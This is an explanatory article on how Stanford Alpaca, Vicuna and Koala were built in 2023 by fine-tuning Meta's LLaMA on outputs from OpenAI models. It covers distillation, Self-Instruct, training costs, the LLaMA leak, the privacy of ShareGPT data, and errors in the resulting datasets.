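# Stanford Alpaca and the 2023 models trained on ChatGPT outputs

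## What did it take to copy a chatbot in early 2023?

Stanford Alpaca is a language model that a group at Stanford University announced on 13 March 2023. The group made it by further training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 requests with answers that one of OpenAI's models had written. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca* (2023), put the total cost below $600. Over the next three weeks, other groups built Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All in similar ways. Stanford closed its public demo after eight days, but by then other people had the data, the training method and working copies. These models are of little technical interest today, but the episode is worth studying because it happened quickly and mostly in public, so one can see fairly exactly when it became too late to withdraw anything.

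### Base models and chatbots

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This stage, called pretraining, uses nearly all the computation. The resulting base model can continue any text, which is a different skill from answering a question.

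GPT-3, the base model OpenAI introduced in 2020, shows the difference. It was trained to predict the next word of internet text, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this as one reason it so often failed to do what users asked. When OpenAI prompted it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain the big bang, explain evolution. That is a reasonable continuation, since the original prompt could easily have come from a list of similar ones.

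The usual remedy is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. For a chatbot, the examples are requests paired with good answers, known as instruction data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, wrote detailed guidelines for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by the contractors. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several model outputs from best to worst. The researchers trained a second network to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to score well with it. Contractors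 preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred outputs from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

This training took little computation by OpenAI's standards. Fine-tuning on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning version took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A university lab would have had more trouble finding the people and the prompts. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers using its API, the paid connection through which programs send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and a lab had no such customers. It could have used free academic collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, but when Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these, with about a million examples from each, contractors preferred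 InstructGPT's outputs nearly four times out of five. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which somewhat favored InstructGPT. Still, the researchers give a plausible reason for the result, which is that academic collections lean towards classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

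OpenAI suggested that this second stage mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. A single side experiment at Meta hinted at the same thing. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, briefly fine-tuned their largest model on instructions and saw its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rise from 63.4% to 68.9%. If the second stage teaches a model so little, a lab with a good base model needs only a modest number of good answers, and it may not matter much whether people wrote them.

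### Learning from a teacher's text

Getting the answers from another model is a form of distillation: training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The classic version uses more than the teacher's answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had the student match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. The student's training loss is

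$$-\sum_{k} q(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for answer $k$ given input $x$, and $p$ is the student's. A confident teacher puts almost everything on one answer, so Hinton and colleagues first flattened its distribution by dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number they called the temperature.

This worked well on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller one was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they raised its baseline score for that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

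With text there is a cruder option. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted to shrink translation models and tried three methods, among them word-level and sequence-level distillation. In word-level distillation the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word, as Hinton and colleagues would have done it. In sequence-level distillation the aim is to match the teacher over whole sentences. Doing that exactly would mean summing over every possible sentence, which is hopeless, so Kim and Rush kept only the best translation $\hat{y}$ that a search through the teacher's outputs could find for each source sentence $s$. The loss then shrinks to

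$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

and this is just the ordinary loss for training on a text. The student learns from the teacher's translation exactly as if a person had written it.

In Kim and Rush's English-to-German experiment, the student trained on text alone beat the word-level student, even though the teacher gave its top translation only 1.3% of the total probability on average and the student got no information about the rest. From Thai to English, the two students did about equally well. The survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains, as Kim and Rush did, that text alone can be enough because the teacher's preferred output is a simpler and less ambiguous target than the original data. Translation is a narrow task, though, and Kim and Rush had millions of sentence pairs for German.

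They also had full access to their own teacher, which someone copying a commercial model usually lacks. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on a language model specialised in statistics, notes that word-level distillation needs the teacher's internal scores, which are often unavailable through a closed API, while sequence-level distillation needs only finished answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, call sequence-level distillation "model imitation" when the teacher is proprietary. The imitator sends in prompts, collects the answers and fine-tunes another base model on them, without seeing the teacher's weights, training data or architecture. Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All are imitation models in this sense. A language model can also write the prompts by extending a short list of human-written examples, as in the Self-Instruct method,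 which Stanford adapted.

A few tens of thousands of answers cover very little of what the teacher model can do, and for everything else the student model depends on the abilities of its base model.

### Processors, a teacher and a base model

Taori and colleagues named two obstacles to building a good instruction-following model on an academic budget: a strong base model and high-quality instruction data. They hardly mention computing power, which by 2023 was no longer an obstacle for fine-tuning. Their first training run cost less than $100 and took three hours on eight A100s, data-centre processors that Nvidia had introduced in 2020 and that anyone could rent. Pretraining the smallest LLaMA model, on which Alpaca was built, had taken Meta 82,432 processor-hours on A100s, over 3,400 times Stanford's 24. Stanford paid at most about $4 per processor-hour, and at that rate the pretraining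 would have cost around $340,000, not counting failed experiments. Renting processors was therefore enough only if someone else had already paid for pretraining and shared the weights.

The instruction data came from more than one OpenAI model, and accounts of the episode often confuse them. Alpaca's came from text-davinci-003. VentureBeat (2022) reported that OpenAI announced this model in late November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT, as part of what it called the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's index of these models, which Yutong quoted on a Microsoft support forum, lists code-davinci-002 as a base model, text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model built on it, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. ChatGPT is a different GPT-3.5 model, fine-tuned for conversation, and it behaves differently from text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically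 shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were. Their report that Alpaca performed about as well as text-davinci-003 is not direct evidence of how it compared with ChatGPT.

Programs could query text-davinci-003 through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT was available only on OpenAI's website until 1 March 2023, according to The Decoder (2023). On that day OpenAI began selling API access to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of the existing GPT-3.5 models.

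Some imitators did not have to pay for ChatGPT's outputs, because users had been publishing their conversations on a website called ShareGPT. *Vicuna* (2023), the model's announcement by the academic group LMSYS, describes fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations collected there, at a training cost of about $300. Koala also used ChatGPT conversations. Gudibande and colleagues, who gathered some 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues for their own experiments, point out that this provides a large, varied dataset for free, without using OpenAI's API.

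The last requirement was a base model. Open ones existed before 2023, but they were weak for their size. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a better family on 24 February, in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta used more computing power in training so that the models would need less in use. Scaling researchers at the time recommended about 200 billion tokens of text for a model of 10 billion parameters. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion, and Touvron and colleagues report that models of that size were still improving at that point. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it ran on a single graphics processor.

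| Model | Parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (open, 2022) | 20 billion | 33.6% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 35.1% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 46.9% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4% |
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 77.4% |

These figures all come from Touvron and colleagues. Alpaca started from LLaMA's smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters and slightly outscored an open model almost three times its size. But it scored far below code-davinci-002, the model from which OpenAI had developed Alpaca's teacher, on an exam where guessing alone earns 25%.

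### The leak

Meta licensed LLaMA only for noncommercial research and would grant access case by case to academic researchers, to people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and to industry research laboratories. But approved applicants received the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on.

The arrangement lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, a link to download LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link was to a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Somebody filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the torrent link. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology firm's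 proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its release strategy, conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and began sending takedown requests.

Meanwhile, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one person ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single A100 GPU, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter one on a MacBook. A third person, Alfredo Ortega, turned LLaMA into a chatbot, which other users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the approval process would not have prevented that misuse even without the leak.

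Opinion was split between two existing camps. Fortune (2023) described one that wanted models open so that outsiders could find their flaws, and another that feared what bad actors would do with them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both, because its model was still relatively closed to the general public but, as Meserole told CyberScoop, "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

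Alpaca probably didn't depend much on the leak. Its makers were academic researchers, whom Meta had invited to apply for access, and they thanked Meta for releasing the models. The leak mattered more to people who came later, because anyone could now get the base model without asking. Most people still lacked the know-how to turn it into a chatbot. CyberScoop thought that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill, which was reasonable in the first week of March, but Stanford published its recipe for Alpaca ten days after the leak.

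## How was Alpaca built for less than $600?

Stanford's researchers took most of their method from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which had come out three months earlier. *Self-Instruct* described a way to make instruction data without hiring people to write it. It used GPT-3's tendency to answer a request with more requests, which is unhelpful in a chatbot but useful for generating new tasks.

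### Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues, with their labmates at the University of Washington, wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. The collection, available on Hugging Face as *self instruct seed*, includes recipes, database queries, a plan for a week in Seattle and the opening of a horror film. One of the shortest tasks has the instruction "What is the relation between the given pairs?", the input "Night : Day :: Right : Left", and the answer "The relation between the given pairs is that they are opposites." Not all of the answers are sensible. In one, a person with a fever and a cough is told that it may be pneumonia and that antibiotics are probably worth trying.

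From there the method runs in a loop:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two model-written. Number them as a list of tasks and let GPT-3 continue from number 9.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input, where the task needs one, and then an answer. For classification tasks, have it choose the answer first and write an input to match. (In the usual order, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences for a task about spotting grammar errors.)
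4. Throw out malformed examples and near-duplicates, add the remaining tasks to the pool, and start again.

To find near-duplicates, Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share. For instructions $a$ and $b$ it comes to

$$F(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in words and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against everything already in the pool. "Write a short poem about the sea" scores 0.92 against "Write a poem about the sea", so it would go. "Compose some verses describing the ocean" scores 0.17 and would stay, although it is the same task. The filter is crude, but it is cheap and people still use it: *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models with little data, has the same threshold.

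Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600 in API fees. The quality was mediocre. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and 54% of the examples had nothing wrong with them.

Training on them still worked. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output and tested it on 119 language tasks that were new to it. They used ROUGE-L again, this time to compare the model's answers with reference answers, and the score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8. Some of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because plain GPT-3 tended to ramble past the end of its answer, and a model can learn to stop from quite bad examples. But the researchers also wrote 252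 requests that were more practical and judged the answers themselves, and on these the fine-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of that InstructGPT version.

A side experiment in the same paper comes closest to what Stanford did. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better when fine-tuned on the rewritten answers than on the originals. They also found that the benefit of more data nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, so Stanford probably needed fewer than the 52,000 it used.

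### What Stanford changed

Stanford lists its changes to the Self-Instruct method on the project's code page. The most important was to have text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. Self-Instruct had trained a model on its own outputs, so training LLaMA on text from a stronger model turned the method into distillation.

Because the new teacher model, text-davinci-003, followed instructions, Stanford could also use a simpler prompt that told it what to write. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reproduces the prompt. It calls for 20 varied tasks in English, each a sentence or two long, with realistic inputs where needed. It rules out anything a text model cannot do, such as waking somebody at 5pm. It also limits each answer to 100 words, which probably contributed to Alpaca's short answers, along with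 text-davinci-003's own style.

Stanford followed these requirements with three complete seed examples, numbered 1 to 3, and left number 4 for the model to fill in. Stanford's generation script stopped the model when it reached number 20, so a single request could return up to 16 new examples with inputs and answers. Wang and colleagues had used separate requests to invent instructions, sort them and answer them. OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the answer, so every extra request cost money. Stanford dropped the sorting step and kept one example per instruction.

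The script also contains a change that is missing from Stanford's list. It always draws the three seeds from the 175 human-written tasks, so model-written tasks never return to the prompt and are used only to check for duplicates. This removes the bootstrapping from Self-Instruct, so a bad model-written task could not lead to more bad tasks. The prompts would seldom have repeated, because there are about 878,000 ways to pick three tasks out of 175. Stanford reported that its data was much more diverse than Wang and colleagues' data, based on a preliminary look at the verbs and objects in the instructions, although removing the bootstrapping might be expected to reduce variety.

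Stanford's filters were close to the originals. The script discards instructions that have three words or fewer, have more than 150 words, or contain words such as "image", "map" or "music". It also discards those that begin with "Write a program", because the model kept adding that phrase to existing tasks, which made it unclear whether the answer should be code or a result. It removes near-duplicates at the same 0.7 threshold, but no filter checks whether an answer is correct.

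This left 52,002 examples, around 40% of them with an input. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in instruction data, includes an example that appears to come from this set. The instruction, which has no input, is "Name two deserts in the Sahara." The answer names the Great Western Erg and the Great Eastern Erg.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the answers

Stanford put each example into a fixed template before training. For the Sahara example, the model would have seen these parts, one after another:

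| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A sentence announcing an instruction, then "Write a response that appropriately completes the request." | No |
| Instruction | The heading "Instruction", then "Name two deserts in the Sahara." | No |
| Response heading | The heading "Response" | No |
| Answer | The teacher's sentence naming the two ergs | Yes |

Examples with an input had a slightly different opening and one more heading. The public demo put whatever a user typed into the instruction slot, so the model always received requests in the format it was trained on.

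The training loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is everything in the template before the answer and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer. At each position, LLaMA sees the request and the answer so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that text-davinci-003 actually wrote. If that was 50%, the token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it was 1%, the token adds 4.6. Training nudges the weights so that the teacher's tokens become more likely. This is Kim and Rush's sequence-level loss written out token by token, and it is also the loss from pretraining, apart from the omission of the request. A false answer counts for exactly as much as a true one.

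The omission takes only a few lines of code, which larrylawl (2023) reproduces in *Simple solution to training causal LMs with seq2seq objective*. The code joins the request and the answer, copies the result to use as the target, and overwrites the request in that copy with a value the software ignores. The reason for this is that a chatbot has to answer requests but doesn't need to write them. The omission may have made little difference for Alpaca. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, repeated the Alpaca training with ten different weights on the request, from zero to full, and found no significant effect with Stanford's data. They did find an effect with data whose answers were much shorter than the requests. In Alpaca's data, the answers are on average about three times as long as the requests.

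Stanford's main settings for the 7-billion-parameter model were ordinary ones:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Examples per update of the weights | 128 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.00002 |
| Passes through the data | 3 |
| Longest example allowed | 512 tokens |

Fine-tuning took about 1,200 updates. Huerta-Enochian and Ko counted 4.4 million tokens in the dataset, so three passes come to about 13 million, excluding the template's fixed text. Meta had pretrained the same model on a trillion tokens.

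Memory was a tighter constraint than time. Stanford estimated that fine-tuning a model of this size takes about 112 gigabytes, because the processors must store four numbers for every weight, at four bytes each: the weight itself, its current correction, and two running averages of past corrections. The larger A100 processor has 80 gigabytes. The researchers therefore used standard software from Hugging Face to split the model across several processors, and the first run took three hours on eight of them.

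Others soon did the same training faster. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took 80 minutes on four A100s. That is less than a quarter of Stanford's processor time and would have cost a little over $20 at the rate Stanford paid.

### What the $600 covered

Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,002 examples, or less than one cent each. Text-davinci-003 cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so $500 would have bought 25 million tokens, more than five times as many as the finished dataset contains. If the bill was close to $500, most of it paid for prompts and for examples that the filters removed.

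Stanford described this as much lower than the cost of Self-Instruct, which is a slight exaggeration. Wang and colleagues had paid about $600 for Self-Instruct's 82,439 examples, or 0.7 cents each. But the answers in those examples averaged 19 words, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues reported an average of 44 in their combined version of Alpaca's original and cleaned data, so Stanford got more text for its money. The same number of tokens would have cost under $50 at the price of ChatGPT's model, which went on sale to programmers twelve days before Alpaca was announced.

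Buying from OpenAI also saved a good deal of time. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 seeds but used smaller open models to write the tasks, which took around 20 days for 15,000 instructions.

Training added less than $100 to the cost, compared with the $338 that Wang and colleagues had paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3. Stanford also had the weights of its model, while the fine-tuned GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers.

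The largest cost missing from the $600 is that of developing LLaMA. Pretraining the smallest model cost about $340,000, and Meta also had to work out how to do it. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole family took 2,048 A100s about five months. That is over 7 million processor-hours, or roughly $30 million at Stanford's rental rate, although a company with its own data centres presumably pays less.

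OpenAI does not publish its costs, but *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) cites an outside estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. Text-davinci-003 was a later model, and OpenAI also paid for contractors, experiments and failed runs while developing it.

The figure of less than $600 covers data and training but leaves out labour. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) counts five doctoral students and three faculty members on the project, which took less than two months. One student's pay for a week was probably more than the budget for data and training. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, was modest about the group's contribution, telling the Daily that the dataset was "just a combination of known ideas" and that "much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA".

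The $600 figure is a fair estimate of what it cost to make a chatbot in March 2023 for someone who already had LLaMA's weights and an OpenAI account, though a poor estimate of the cost of creating one from nothing. The first cost is the one that matters for how quickly chatbots can be copied, and it soon fell. Stanford published its data with the announcement, as a 21.7-megabyte file, and anyone who downloaded it could avoid the $500 cost of generating it.

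### Errors in the data

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues released the file without correcting its mistakes. They acknowledge in the accompanying data sheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, that some instructions may make no sense and have no good answer. They had no plans to correct the mistakes later.

Volunteers started a corrected version, AlpacaDataCleaned, using both hand editing and automatic rules. Huerta-Enochian and Ko list the faults the volunteers set out to fix. Some answers were wrong, empty or just "N/A". Some instructions made no sense, combined two requests or asked for pictures.

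Weber-Genzel and colleagues print what appears to be one of the faulty examples. The instruction is "Recognize the following bird's species." The input has only the words "Image of a bird" instead of a picture, and the answer is "Western Great Egret (Ardea alba maxima)." Text-davinci-003 had no picture and made up an answer, and a student model trained on this example learns to do the same. Stanford's list of forbidden words included "image", but the script checked only the instruction, and here the word is in the input.

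It is hard to say how common such errors were. In Self-Instruct, 54% of the examples were faultless, but they came from a weaker teacher model, so that figure can't be applied to Alpaca. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 of Stanford's examples that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with a similar one that was in it. Three of the researchers compared the pairs without knowing which example was which, and ended up with 146 examples that all three agreed were faulty. But the volunteers had already changed or removed all 300, so the result is weak evidence about the other 50,000 or so. Even the experts sometimes overlooked important details and changed their minds during discussion.

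Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and only 9,229 scored 4.5 or more. LLaMA fine-tuned on those alone did better than Alpaca on four sets of test requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 requests and preferred the new model on 63 and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties. A random selection of the same size did worse than the graded one, so using less data did not by itself explain the improvement. On the MMLU exam, however, the models trained on all the data scored higher, by 40.9% to 38.8% at the smaller model size. Evidently, at least some of the 82% of examples with lower grades were still useful.

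The cleaned dataset's maintainers later also combined it with answers from GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, and the average answer grew from 65 tokens to 163. A model trained on "cleaned Alpaca" today therefore learns partly from GPT-4, so comparing it with the original Alpaca measures more than the effect of removing mistakes.

### What Alpaca got wrong

In the group's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that Alpaca could produce toxic text, stereotypes and fluent misinformation. They had not trained it to be safe, and gave this as one of their reasons for restricting it to academic research.

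The most common failure the researchers saw was hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. Alpaca seemed to do this more than text-davinci-003 did. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city. According to the researchers, Dodoma had replaced it as the capital in 1974.

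## How were Vicuna, Koala and the other models built?

Stanford trained Alpaca on single requests with short answers. A language model had made up all of these except the 175 seed tasks. The groups that came next wanted longer conversations about things people really ask. OpenAI kept its records of such conversations private, but some ChatGPT users were publishing their own.

### ShareGPT

ChatGPT's first users mostly shared its answers as screenshots. On 5 December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's launch, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing conversations as links. When a user clicked its button, the extension copied the conversation into ShareGPT's database and returned a permanent web address. *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days.

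The developers' documentation for ShareGPT, preserved on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, shows how outsiders could collect conversations in bulk. The site had a public page for browsing examples and an API that let any program list conversations, 50 at a time, sorted by newest or most viewed. Each entry included the conversation's identifier, and adding that identifier to the end of a fixed web address gave the link to the conversation. A short script could therefore list 50,000 conversations in a thousand requests and download each one.

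The developers switched the list off "due to excess traffic", according to an undated notice in the documentation. The list was probably still working in March 2023, because a copy made through the API includes conversations from that month. By early 2024, reviewers on the Chrome Web Store were complaining that the extension had also stopped working.

By then the conversations had been copied elsewhere. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) used two collections from Hugging Face. The first, downloaded in April 2023, had about 52,000 conversations, and the second, downloaded in June, had about 90,000, including those in the first. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, an anonymous user of 4chan, the message board where the LLaMA link had appeared, allegedly scraped the conversations. Google denied a report that it had trained its chatbot, Bard,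 on ShareGPT data, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023).

Nobody had asked the people who wrote the prompts whether they minded. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait* treats their use of the extension as consent to having their conversations collected and shared. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, thought that users may not have expected their conversations to be made public, and called the episode a data leak. Their view seems closer to the truth, since someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation hasn't agreed to let a stranger train a chatbot on it.

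The conversations were also more personal than the dataset card suggests. The card's anonymous author reasoned that the data should contain little or no personal information because ChatGPT warns users against submitting it. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic detector for personal information on 50,496 conversations, and it flagged about 30,000. Such detectors also flag the names of public figures, so the true number is probably lower. But when the researchers reviewed 200 of the flagged conversations by hand, they found users disclosing details about themselves and other people.

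*WildChat* (2024) collected over a million similar conversations with permission, using two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models and showed every user an agreement about collecting, using and sharing the conversations. This took much longer than downloading ShareGPT, and several groups were in a hurry in March 2023.

### Vicuna

LMSYS, a team of students and faculty from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023. The team had downloaded about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, which needed cleaning because the extension saved ChatGPT's answers as web page code. In the copy on Hugging Face, for example, an answer about the programming language SAS begins with layout codes, including one for dark mode. LMSYS converted the answers to plain text with simple formatting marks, removed inappropriate or poor conversations,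 and split long ones into segments.

Vicuna's 70,000 conversations contained about 40 times as much data as Alpaca's 52,002 examples. LMSYS later assembled 125,000 conversations for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compares them with Alpaca's data. The newer set had 370 million tokens, compared with Alpaca's 4.4 million, and its answers averaged 373 tokens, compared with 65. If the factor of 40 refers to tokens, the original Vicuna data had about 180 million.

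ShareGPT saved LMSYS little money. At the API price for ChatGPT's model, 180 million tokens would have cost around $350, or somewhat more because a program has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message. The prompts were harder to replace because they came from real users who had wanted an answer and often asked follow-up questions. Stanford had been unable to buy anything like them from OpenAI. ShareGPT's users had also done some quality control. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baize* that people tend to share a conversation when they are happy with ChatGPT's answers.

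For training, LMSYS started from Stanford's code and adapted it to conversations with several turns. If $u_k$ is the user's $k$-th message and $a_k$ is the chatbot's answer to it, the loss for one conversation is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \log p(a_{k,t} \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_k,\, a_{k,1}, \ldots, a_{k,t-1})$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and $T_k$ is the number of tokens in the $k$-th. As with Alpaca, only the answers count towards the loss, and with a single answer the two formulas are the same. Since the model now sees the earlier turns as well, it can learn what to do with a request like "make that shorter", which means nothing in isolation.

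Version 1.1 of Vicuna, released on 12 April, corrected the loss computation, according to FastChat, the group's code project. It also changed how turns were separated. The original version used three hash signs, which can appear in ordinary text. The new version ended each answer with a special token, so that software could tell more easily when the model had finished.

LMSYS also raised the maximum length of an example from 512 tokens to 2,048, which increased the memory needed for training. A language model of this type compares each token with the ones before it, and the table of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so four times the length makes the table 16 times as large. To save memory, LMSYS used flash attention, which works through the table in small blocks and never stores the whole of it. It also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes more time because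 it discards many intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.

All this made Vicuna more expensive to train than Alpaca. LMSYS put the ordinary price at $500 for the 7-billion-parameter version and about $1,000 for the 13-billion one, but paid around $140 and $300 by renting spot instances. These are idle machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount but can take back whenever a full-price customer wants them. If that happened during a day-long training run, somebody would normally have to find another machine and restart the job by hand.

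LMSYS used SkyPilot for this, a program that several members of the Vicuna team had helped write. SkyPilot looks for the cheapest suitable machines available and saves the model to online storage. When a cloud company reclaims a machine, SkyPilot finds a replacement, possibly in another data centre, and resumes the job. LMSYS published the configuration files, so other people could get the same discount of roughly two-thirds with a single command. Training the larger model took about a day on eight A100s, at around $1.60 per processor-hour, compared with up to $4 for Stanford.

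Vicuna's weights were awkward to publish because they incorporated LLaMA's weights, which were covered by Meta's licence. LMSYS wrote in an early version of its *FastChat* page that it planned to release them in a form that built on the original LLaMA weights but was "still figuring out a proper way to do so". It settled on a weight diff, a file containing the difference between each Vicuna weight and the corresponding LLaMA weight. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could add the diff to them to get Vicuna's, but the file was useless on its own. After the leak, though, LLaMA was easy to get. From June 2023, LMSYS published complete weights instead of diffs.

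It never planned to release the conversations. Still, anyone who wanted to repeat the training could find similar data on Hugging Face.

### Koala

Another group at Berkeley then released Koala on 3 April. The two teams knew about each other's work and thanked each other's members. Two of Koala's makers, Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace, later wrote *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which is much more critical of this kind of model.

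Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, used ShareGPT too, but mixed it with six other sources:

- ShareGPT: about 60,000 dialogues, which fell to 30,000 after the group removed duplicates and other languages than English.
- HC3, a set of questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT: 60,000 human answers and 27,000 from ChatGPT.
- Alpaca's data: 52,000 examples.
- Open Instruction Generalist, a public collection: about 30,000 examples from the parts on school mathematics, on turning poems into songs, and on plots and dialogue.
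- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with a human judgement of which was better.
- OpenAI's WebGPT data: about 20,000 questions, each with two answers that people had rated.
- OpenAI's summarisation data: about 93,000 pairs of summaries, again with a human choice between them.

The last three sources contain both good and bad answers. The Koala group labelled each answer with a phrase such as "a helpful answer" or "an unhelpful answer" and trained on both kinds, rather than using the comparisons for reinforcement learning as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. When people used the finished model, it always received the positive label. This let the model learn from the bad answers without being prompted to produce them.

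Training Koala for two passes through the data took six hours on eight A100s. Geng and colleagues estimated that this would typically cost less than $100 on interruptible machines.

The Koala researchers trained two versions. Koala-Distill used only ShareGPT and HC3, and Koala-All used all seven sources. They expected Koala-All to be at least somewhat better, so they made it their main model. About 100 crowd workers then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Half of the 360 test requests came from the set Stanford had used for Alpaca, and half were real users' queries the researchers had found online.

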